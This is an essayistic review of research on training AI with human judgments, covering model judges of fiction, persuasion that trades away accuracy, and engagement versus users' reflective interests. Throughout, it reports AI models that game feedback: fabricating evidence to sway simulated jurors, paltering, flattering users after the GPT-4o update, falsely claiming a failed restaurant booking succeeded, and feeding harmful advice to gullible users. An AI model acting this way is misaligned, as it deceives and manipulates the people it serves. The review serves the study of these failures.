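Both remedies assume that a language model can judge writing roughly as people do. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, Heilig altered the sentences many times, adding technical jargon, references to the body and film noir atmosphere, and the models rated each version's literary quality out of 10.

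The models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with their reasoning features switched on. One highly rated version included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how they rated it. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, told the news agency AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so very different.

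Another experiment seems to point the other way. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took five passages by famous authors, weakened one feature at a time and had the model DeepSeek R1 score the results out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.8 for simplifying the structure and 2.3 for replacing the author's voice with a generic one. The results may differ because impressive words help a text with few other strengths more than one that is already well written. The two experiments also tested different models.

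Fame may have affected R1's scores too. In another test, R1 named the author or work for four of five literary passages, and those four averaged 9.5. The fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. With so few passages, the difference could be chance.

R1 praised the authors' vocabulary in its reasoning, even though simplifying that vocabulary hardly affected the scores. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's written critiques, including those in the *Writing-Zero* method, explain its verdicts.

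Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared a model judge with human readers on 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written each story. This matters because Haverals and Martin found that an authorship label alone can change a verdict. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

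| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers liked the two groups of stories about equally. Of the 11 qualities they rated, only authenticity and elaboration showed a statistically significant difference, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge favoured the AI stories on all 11. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so a developer couldn't use that score to tell a good AI story from a bad one.

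On the human stories, the judge's ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with the readers' (0.01). Readers' creativity ratings correlated closely with novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated most closely with elaboration, so a system trained on that judge would learn to add detail.

Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, an open model, and other judges may do better. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that agreement between models and people is generally low to moderate, depending on the task and what they are rating.

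### Ordinary readers and experts

The public's good opinion of AI writing extends to poetry. In a 2024 experiment that *Technologies of Literature* discusses, non-experts rated poems on qualities such as creativity and atmosphere, and generally preferred AI poems written in the style of famous poets to the poets' own. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, who ran the experiment, suggest that the AI poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand.

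Experts have been much more critical of AI writing. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024), creative writing experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to professional stories and to stories by language models from 2023. The AI stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as the professional ones. When language models applied the same tests, no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

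Those models are now very old. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a newer comparison. Trained writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers judged the excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the AI models had only a prompt, experts strongly preferred the human writers, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, experts preferred the AI's excerpts, and ordinary readers shifted in the same direction.

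Experts and ordinary readers therefore don't have to disagree. They disagreed about chatbots' default style, perhaps because developers had trained that style on non-experts' ratings, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. The disagreement also doesn't prove that ordinary readers would change their minds if they took longer, because experts differ from them in practice and taste as well as in how carefully they read.

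One way to bring expert judgement into training is to have a professional writer improve an AI draft, then use the two versions as a preference pair in which the edited one ranks higher. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models partly on such edits. When one of these models chose among drafts, experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time.

Fein and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward model on that project's five test sets. On the set based on experts' edits, it chose the better version 48% of the time, no better than guessing. It did well on only one of the other four, scoring 67%. Part of the problem may be that it was trained on whole stories by people but tested on edited drafts, mostly written by AI. Even so, training on Reddit votes did little to help it recognise the improvements professionals make.

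This method counts writing as good if a professional wouldn't need to correct it. An editor has to read closely and come up with something better, so an edit is usually a more considered judgement than a vote. But changing individual sentences won't fix a dull plot, and Fein and colleagues think such edits are better suited to judging style than whole stories.

A panel of experts can judge the whole story, though it costs more. Fein and colleagues cite classic research in which expert readers largely agreed when ranking stories and poems. Experts in other fields don't always agree. Baldo and colleagues mention psychiatrists who agreed poorly about AI replies even with a shared scoring guide. Even when a panel agrees, it may be expressing its profession's current taste, so its verdict settles the matter only for someone who already accepts these experts as suitable judges.

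### The twentieth story

Some faults are hard even for an expert to see in a single story. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* gives "emotions dyed and draped over sentences", from a story about AI and grief, as another example of the "eyeball kick". The phrase makes a reader stop and picture something, and a language model can produce any number of similar phrases.

In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern describes the resulting sameness as a side effect of training on preferences. It affects images as well as prose, so people talk of "the Midjourney look", named after a popular image generator. Some models would write only rhyming poems.

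A small preference can have such a large effect because reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize average reward. Suppose readers choose a rhyming poem over an equally good unrhymed one 60% of the time. The usual formula for converting choices into rewards gives rhyme about 0.4 extra points. Unless something else in training prevents it, the model gets the highest reward by rhyming every time, even though readers chose the unrhymed poem 40% of the time. This can happen without any reader making a mistake or asking for every poem to rhyme.

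Asking people to rate work again later could reveal this problem. A developer could have readers rate a story, read 20 more by the same model and then rate the first one again. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, delayed ratings exposed real disappointment after buyers had learned something new about the product. These readers would learn only what the model's other stories were like. If their ratings fell, they might have noticed a trick that fooled them at first, or they might just be tired of it. The developer would have to decide whether that boredom counts against the story or only against the model.

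For long fiction, reviews by people who have read the book are more considered than quick votes. The survey describes NovelCritique, a fairly small model that Yang and Jin (2025) trained on reader reviews to evaluate whole books. Its ratings matched people's ratings better than those of the general-purpose GPT-4o. Reviews have their own bias, since people who gave up on a book may never review it.

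### Attractive cash machines

Designers have an advantage over novelists because part of their success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Researchers can time people as they use a page and count their mistakes.

Kurosu and Kashimura (1995), in *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, showed 252 people 26 layouts for a cash machine screen. People rated how beautiful each layout was and how easy it looked to use, and the two ratings correlated at 0.59. Apparent ease of use was more closely related to beauty than to the features the researchers expected to make the machine easier to use in practice.

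Those people had only looked at the layouts. In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had people use versions of a simulated cash machine that varied in attractiveness and ease of use. Afterwards, people still rated the attractive versions as more usable, and actual usability had no clear effect on the ratings.

Tuch and colleagues (2012) found the reverse in a later experiment, *Is beautiful really usable?*, in which 80 people looked for items in one of four versions of an online shop. An attractive design didn't make the shop seem easier to use, but people found the shop uglier after using a version that was hard to use. The researchers had made the harder versions very hard, and they think frustration affected people's opinion of the design. Using a product may therefore correct a first impression only when the product's faults are bad enough to frustrate people.

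The same could happen with pages made by AI. On the website WebDev Arena, two models each build a web page from the same request, and the user votes for the better one. A model will probably lose the vote if a button on its page does nothing, but it may not lose over a slightly confusing menu. Voters who don't use a screen reader are also unlikely to notice that a page doesn't work with one. Training on such votes would tend to make pages more attractive while leaving faults that irritate people only after several visits.

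A developer can catch many of these faults by giving people a task to complete on the page and recording how long they take and where they go wrong. Those measurements can't show whether visitors like the look of the page, so the developer still needs their votes.

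## Does optimising for persuasion cost accuracy?

Visitors can like a web page and still fail to find the menu, so a designer has to check separately whether they like it and whether they can use it. A client who commissions a speech to change people's minds has no separate result to check, because the speech has worked for the client if the audience is persuaded. A developer who rewards a model for changing people's minds is therefore measuring the outcome the client wants.

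The listener usually wants to believe what is true, which is a different goal from the client's. Suppose a listener is 50% sure of a claim before a conversation and 80% sure afterwards, and the model's reward is the difference, 0.3. The model gets the same reward whether the claim is true and the listener has moved closer to the truth, or the claim is false and the listener has moved further away. The reward therefore measures progress towards the client's goal, even though it comes from the listener.

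Persuasion and accuracy would rarely conflict if the truth were much easier to argue for than falsehood. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives reasons for and against expecting this. True accounts are consistent with themselves and with what people have already observed, so anyone defending a falsehood may have to hide contradictions. But that person can also choose whatever premises will convince the listener, including false ones that an honest speaker wouldn't use.

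### More persuasion, less accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model that was trying to change their mind. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Another model, with access to web search, then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its scores correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

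Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to concentrate on facts and evidence, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows the results of changing the model instead of the instruction.

| Change | Effect on agreement (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
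|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Extra training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

The comparison between versions of GPT-4o shows only a correlation, because OpenAI may have changed many things between them. The top row is better evidence of the effect of optimisation. That reward model was trained on real people's changes of opinion, and choosing replies by its scores slightly reduced their accuracy.

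These results could mean that false claims persuade people, or that persuasive models happen to make more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. Persuasiveness rose with the total number of claims, and once they accounted for that, the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

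*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than every group of humans. When limited to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 claims and only matched the debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

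The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. If people respond to the number of apparent facts and can't tell which are false, false claims persuade them as well as true ones. Inaccuracy would then be a by-product of making many claims, and rewarding persuasion wouldn't discourage it.

### Training on a simulated audience

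Most of those models had no special training in persuasion. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over customers, voters and social-media users. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Training made Qwen and Llama more likely to write messages like the winner. The table shows a second method, in which they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for false or misleading claims.

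| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, mostly only slightly. In the sixth, the model won more often while becoming more accurate. When El and Zou described the simulated audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales claims still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't.

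Misleading pitches can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. They were rare; one praised a watch case's soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Even if every misleading pitch had won its contest, they would account for only about 1.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained in win rate. Real people also chose the trained model's pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

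*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. A model plays the prosecutor in trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and a second model plays the juror. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence is a fabrication. The reward is almost entirely the change in the juror's probability of convicting over three rounds. Against a juror who began with a 10% probability of convicting, training raised the smaller model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six.

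In this setting, false claims look more like a means of persuasion. Across 8,800 transcripts, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, even after adjusting for the strength of each case. But several honest tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with a change in belief. A simulated juror may also be persuaded by things that wouldn't persuade a person.

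Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes, since the models became worse during training at recognising their own unsupported claims. Wei and colleagues taught them to recognise these claims almost perfectly, but the models used just as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic reduced the smaller model's use of them by 57%, but persuasiveness rose by only 27%, compared with about 75% in the original training, which used a different prompt. In the larger model, starting from a stronger model's honest examples gave a better compromise, with 60% fewer such tactics and a 49% rise in persuasiveness.

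Rewarding outcomes doesn't always increase deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested a model with a business incentive to deceive. The model deceived 51% of the time before training, and training it with outcome rewards produced no clear increase, though more training might have produced one.

### Do the facts have to be true?

Experiments on conspiracy theories give the most direct evidence of what persuades real people. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with an AI model reduce belief in such theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. In their follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), 1,290 Americans described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory in one of several versions of the conversation.

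| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| People know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The conversation is a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so the other features may still have smaller effects. The short replies contained a third fewer claims and were no less persuasive, so choosing the right facts may matter more than including many.

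In these conversations, changing the listener's mind generally meant correcting it, so the client and the listener wanted much the same thing. The experiment therefore can't show whether the facts had to be true to persuade people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models argue for and against conspiracy theories. The 3,996 participants chose theories they were unsure about, and nearly all of the theories were false.

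When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, the share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. The rise in belief shrank partly because the model no longer argued for the theory in some conversations. Where it still did, the effect was only 64% of its earlier size, so the false claims probably accounted for some of the original effect.

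This seems to contradict the finding that fabrication didn't help in political conversations, possibly because most political issues have plenty of true facts on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has fewer in its favour, so a model has more to gain by inventing some. But more invention isn't always more persuasive. When arguing for the theories, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41% of its claims false, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 points with 89% false.

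Facts may matter less when a client wants people to act than when the client wants to change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between a conversation's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition. Telling the model to provide information about the issue made it better at changing attitudes but not behaviour. A model trained to collect signatures might therefore learn different tactics from one trained to change opinions.

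### A speech with nothing false in it

GPT-4o made people more confident in false theories even when it was instructed to be accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", using true statements to mislead, for example by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

A speaker can mislead without leaving anything out. In *JANUS* (2026), Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou gave 12 models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. The models wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution that wanted a particular choice. When writing for the institution, they rarely dropped facts, but they tended to put the favourable ones first and make the others sound milder, for example by describing a cost of up to $8,900 as "just $8,900". The researchers didn't test how this affected readers.

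A made-up example shows what would count as inflation under each of the four answers. A construction firm needs a speech to persuade a town to vote for a bypass. Of ten studies of similar bypasses, five found that traffic fell and five found that it didn't. Each study had a 60% chance of finding a fall if such bypasses work and a 40% chance if they don't. A resident who starts out 50% confident that such bypasses work and sees all ten studies stays at 50%.

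The speech describes only the five favourable studies, all accurately. Each multiplies the odds that the bypass will work by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A resident who thinks these are the only studies therefore ends up with a confidence of

1.5⁵ / (1 + 1.5⁵) ≈ 88%.

If experience counts as one outcome among others, the residents' excitement is a real benefit, but the speech has also inflated their estimate of the bypass's chance of working by 38 percentage points. Suppose the bypass is worth 10 to a resident if it works and −10 if it doesn't. It now looks worth about 7.7, but its expected value on the full evidence is 0.

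If the impression the firm ordered is the only outcome that matters, 88% is a success and the bypass result isn't inflated. The firm could still overestimate how long the impression will last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations in their 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the vote is next spring, a survey taken tonight may exaggerate the result even by the firm's own standard.

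A suitable judge of the bypass would know about all ten studies and stay at 50%, so all 38 points would be inflation. But the speech could still be excellent persuasion by Hume's standard.

A fact-checker would find no false statement in what the speaker said. The residents went wrong by assuming that the speaker was giving them a fair picture of the research. Many would object if they learned about the other five studies, but perhaps they shouldn't have expected a fair picture from someone speaking for a construction firm.

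### When the audience knows it is hearing an advocate

Barristers argue for their own side, and people in court don't feel deceived when they learn this. The firm could say that advocacy is just as legitimate for its speaker, or for a chatbot, as long as the town knows who is paying. Human advocates don't set a very high standard of accuracy either. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

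Knowing the speaker's role can be enough to correct for selective evidence. A resident who knows that ten studies exist, and that the speaker mentions all the favourable ones and no others, can hear about five, infer that the other five were unfavourable, and return to an estimate of 50%. The omission then misleads no one, just as a mystery writer's omissions don't mislead readers who know the writer's habits.

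A resident who doesn't know how many studies exist can't make this correction. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses this situation mathematically. The speaker's best strategy is roughly to make a claim, possibly an exaggerated one, and then select evidence that looks as it would if the claim were true. Having more data to choose from helps the speaker even if the data contain no extra information, so a language model that can draw on a vast stock of facts has an advantage.

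People also seem to discount advocacy very little. In the experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the AI kept most of its persuasive effect when people were told it would try to change their minds. Its evidence was mostly sound, so trusting it did them little harm, but people may be just as trusting when the evidence is unsound. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Without feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the wrong adviser only 21% of the time and the right one 67% of the time. The town won't get such feedback until it has built the bypass.

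A court also has an opposing advocate, unlike a private conversation with a chatbot. A developer could imitate the court by measuring the listener's belief only after the other side has replied. The speech for the bypass would then receive no reward, because hearing about the other five studies would return residents' belief to 50%. A speech would still be rewarded if its evidence withstood the reply.

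The conspiracy experiments suggest that this could work. At first, arguments for and against the theories changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. But after a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, people who had heard the case for a theory believed it less than they had at the start, while the effect of the case against it remained. But the method depends on honest replies. If a persuasive model can argue for either side, an opponent willing to mislead could also talk people out of something true.

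## Does satisfaction in the moment track what users would endorse?

A speaker's client and audience may want different things, so we can ask whether the client gained at the audience's expense. We can't make that comparison when someone asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, or just for company, because the same person judges the conversation, takes part in it and lives with the results. If that person is satisfied, it is hard to see who else could object.

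A user who is satisfied in the moment may object later, as the buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping study did. Someone who chats until two in the morning may regret it the next day, even without learning anything new. A user may also come to want different things from life after a year of chatting every night. A developer can get several verdicts from one person and has to decide which to train on.

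### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may hope the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill. The host can't tell these cases apart by looking at the nearly empty bowl.

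Their model gives each user two selves. The far-sighted self decides whether a visit is worthwhile and when to leave. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, and if the item appeals to it, the user stays without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model also fits a chat if we count replies. It needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of a reply to the far-sighted self, while that self still wants something from the conversation.
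- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each reply, that the far-sighted self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a reply tempts the impulsive self to stay for another.

The far-sighted self gets 1/(1 − q) useful replies on average. Temptation then adds another p/(1 − p), which are worth nothing to that self and still take up time. This gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

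net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Chatbot | q | p | Average number of replies | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Useful for longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
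| Too tempting | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who measures only the length of conversations will see the same rise from 4 to 5 whether the chatbot has become more useful or more tempting. If the developer keeps adding temptation, conversations get longer until the user gains nothing from them, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest conversations leave the user with a net benefit of zero. In their model, the people running the platform want to make users happy but wrongly assume that what users do reflects what they want.

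Temptation can still leave the user better off. Suppose the chatbot's charm raises p and adds the same amount to v. At a p of 0.5, the net benefit is then 3, which is better than with no charm. At a p of about 0.84, the average conversation has more than nine replies and the user again gains nothing.

In the model, the far-sighted self's preferences count as the person's real ones, so the pleasure of the extra replies has no weight. A hedonist would count that pleasure, and if each extra reply gave one unit of it, the user would lose nothing, since the time was worth only one unit elsewhere. A developer can therefore use the model to work out what happens after choosing which self to serve, but not to make that choice.

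### The GPT-4o update

Unlike the length of a conversation, a thumbs-up expresses the user's judgement, but users usually click it right after reading a reply, before they have acted on it. OpenAI ran into problems in April 2025 when it gave such clicks more weight in training.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

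A made-up example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The candid reply earns more reward when clicks make up less than a third of the total weight. Above a third, training favours the flattering reply.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no hands-on tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI trusted the trial users and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, it had decided that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

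Someone who takes the impression to be the outcome would have made the same decision, because the users in the trial liked the model. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch if expert testers have doubts, even when such trials look good, which lets suitable judges overrule users' impressions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had instead blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would keep the user as the judge but at a later time.

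Neither account reports that the people who liked the update in the trial changed their minds. The episode is therefore good evidence that users and experts can disagree, but weaker evidence that users later disagree with their own earlier judgments. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was popular even though it remained OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and featured in lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. OpenAI had meant to retire it in August 2025 but kept it until February 2026 after many users protested. Those users had known GPT-4o for months, so a hasty first impression can't explain their loyalty.

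### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

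In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it told a couple celebrating an anniversary that it had booked their table at a rooftop restaurant, although there was no booking and the error message included an instruction not to give false information. This is the same problem as the hidden installation failure, because the couple's delight matters mainly as a sign that they have a table.

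Harmful advice is harder to classify, because the user may get the reassurance they wanted. In the paper's opening example, a user who has been trying to quit asks whether to smoke. The original model strongly advises against it, while the trained model tells a susceptible user that smoking can be good for mental health and that they can always quit later. In the experiments on such advice, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Asking for another rating a few messages later wouldn't have protected them, because the chatbot could raise that rating by changing what they did.

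Most real users would probably not reward such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version with users seeking emotional support, only 2% of whom would reward harmful replies. The chatbot also saw notes on each user's history, much as a commercial chatbot with a memory does. It learned to behave well with nearly everyone and to exploit the 2%. A chef called Mateo admitted to shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and said his wife should be more submissive.

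Ordinary checks can easily miss this. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. This model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before its training on clicks.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harmful replies to users seeking emotional support, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. For example, one user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot said nothing false, but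 it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

The model was small and the researchers designed some users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how common the problem is in practice. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real people would do the same.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Real people seem to reward approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with a user's claims from what it calls social sycophancy, which is excessive approval of the user's actions, opinions or self-image. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them.

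Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The models still approved of what the poster had done in 51% of cases on average. When people described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47% of cases. These models are now at least a year old. GPT-5, released in August 2025, also remained markedly sycophantic on a test of open-ended personal advice.

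The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the supportive version than with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

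| Question | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would you try to repair the relationship? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you ask this adviser again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who trained on quality ratings would choose the supportive version, and users would become less willing to apologise. The same tendency appeared in people's messages to the other person in the dispute, where 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after supportive advice.

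This is strong evidence that people's ratings of advice and its effects on their relationships can move in opposite directions. It doesn't establish that users would later regret the advice, because people stated their intentions straight after receiving it. In the third experiment, nobody had checked who was to blame for the conflict, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. There was also no neutral version to compare with, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

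The fourth answer depends on whether people would still be satisfied if they knew how the advice was produced. Cheng and colleagues told some people that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. People who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. However, the researchers left out the most important fact, which was that they had set up the sycophantic models to take the user's side. People often described these models as "objective" or "fair". Someone who learned that the chatbot would have approved of almost anything might feel much less vindicated, but the experiments didn't test this.

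### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, puts great weight on users' autonomy. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI makes as many of its rules as possible into guidelines that users can override, even implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate lifts the rule against swearing. This resembles the defence of consumer choice that supports the second answer.

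Other rules limit that choice. The document discourages sycophancy and forbids using the models for manipulation, so it matters how a model pleases people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the models should benefit users, not increase revenue or time on the site in ways that do users no good. People can benefit from things they don't enjoy at the time, so this is closest to the first answer, which counts experience as one result among others.

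Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on reflection. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise engagement, and accepts people's reliance on Claude where they would endorse it on reflection. This makes the user, when thinking more carefully, the suitable judge of a conversation, which is a version of the third answer. The constitution also includes something like the disclosure test, saying that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone.

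Such rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully reflect its own document. Its rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but the combined reward in training favoured sycophantic answers.

### When the system shapes the later verdict

When we appeal to what users would endorse on reflection, we assume they are fairly independent judges. After a year of nightly conversations with a companion chatbot, a user may sincerely approve of it because it has changed what they care about. The people who protested against losing GPT-4o may have been defending something valuable, or their attachment may have been an effect of using it. We can't tell which from the strength of their protests.

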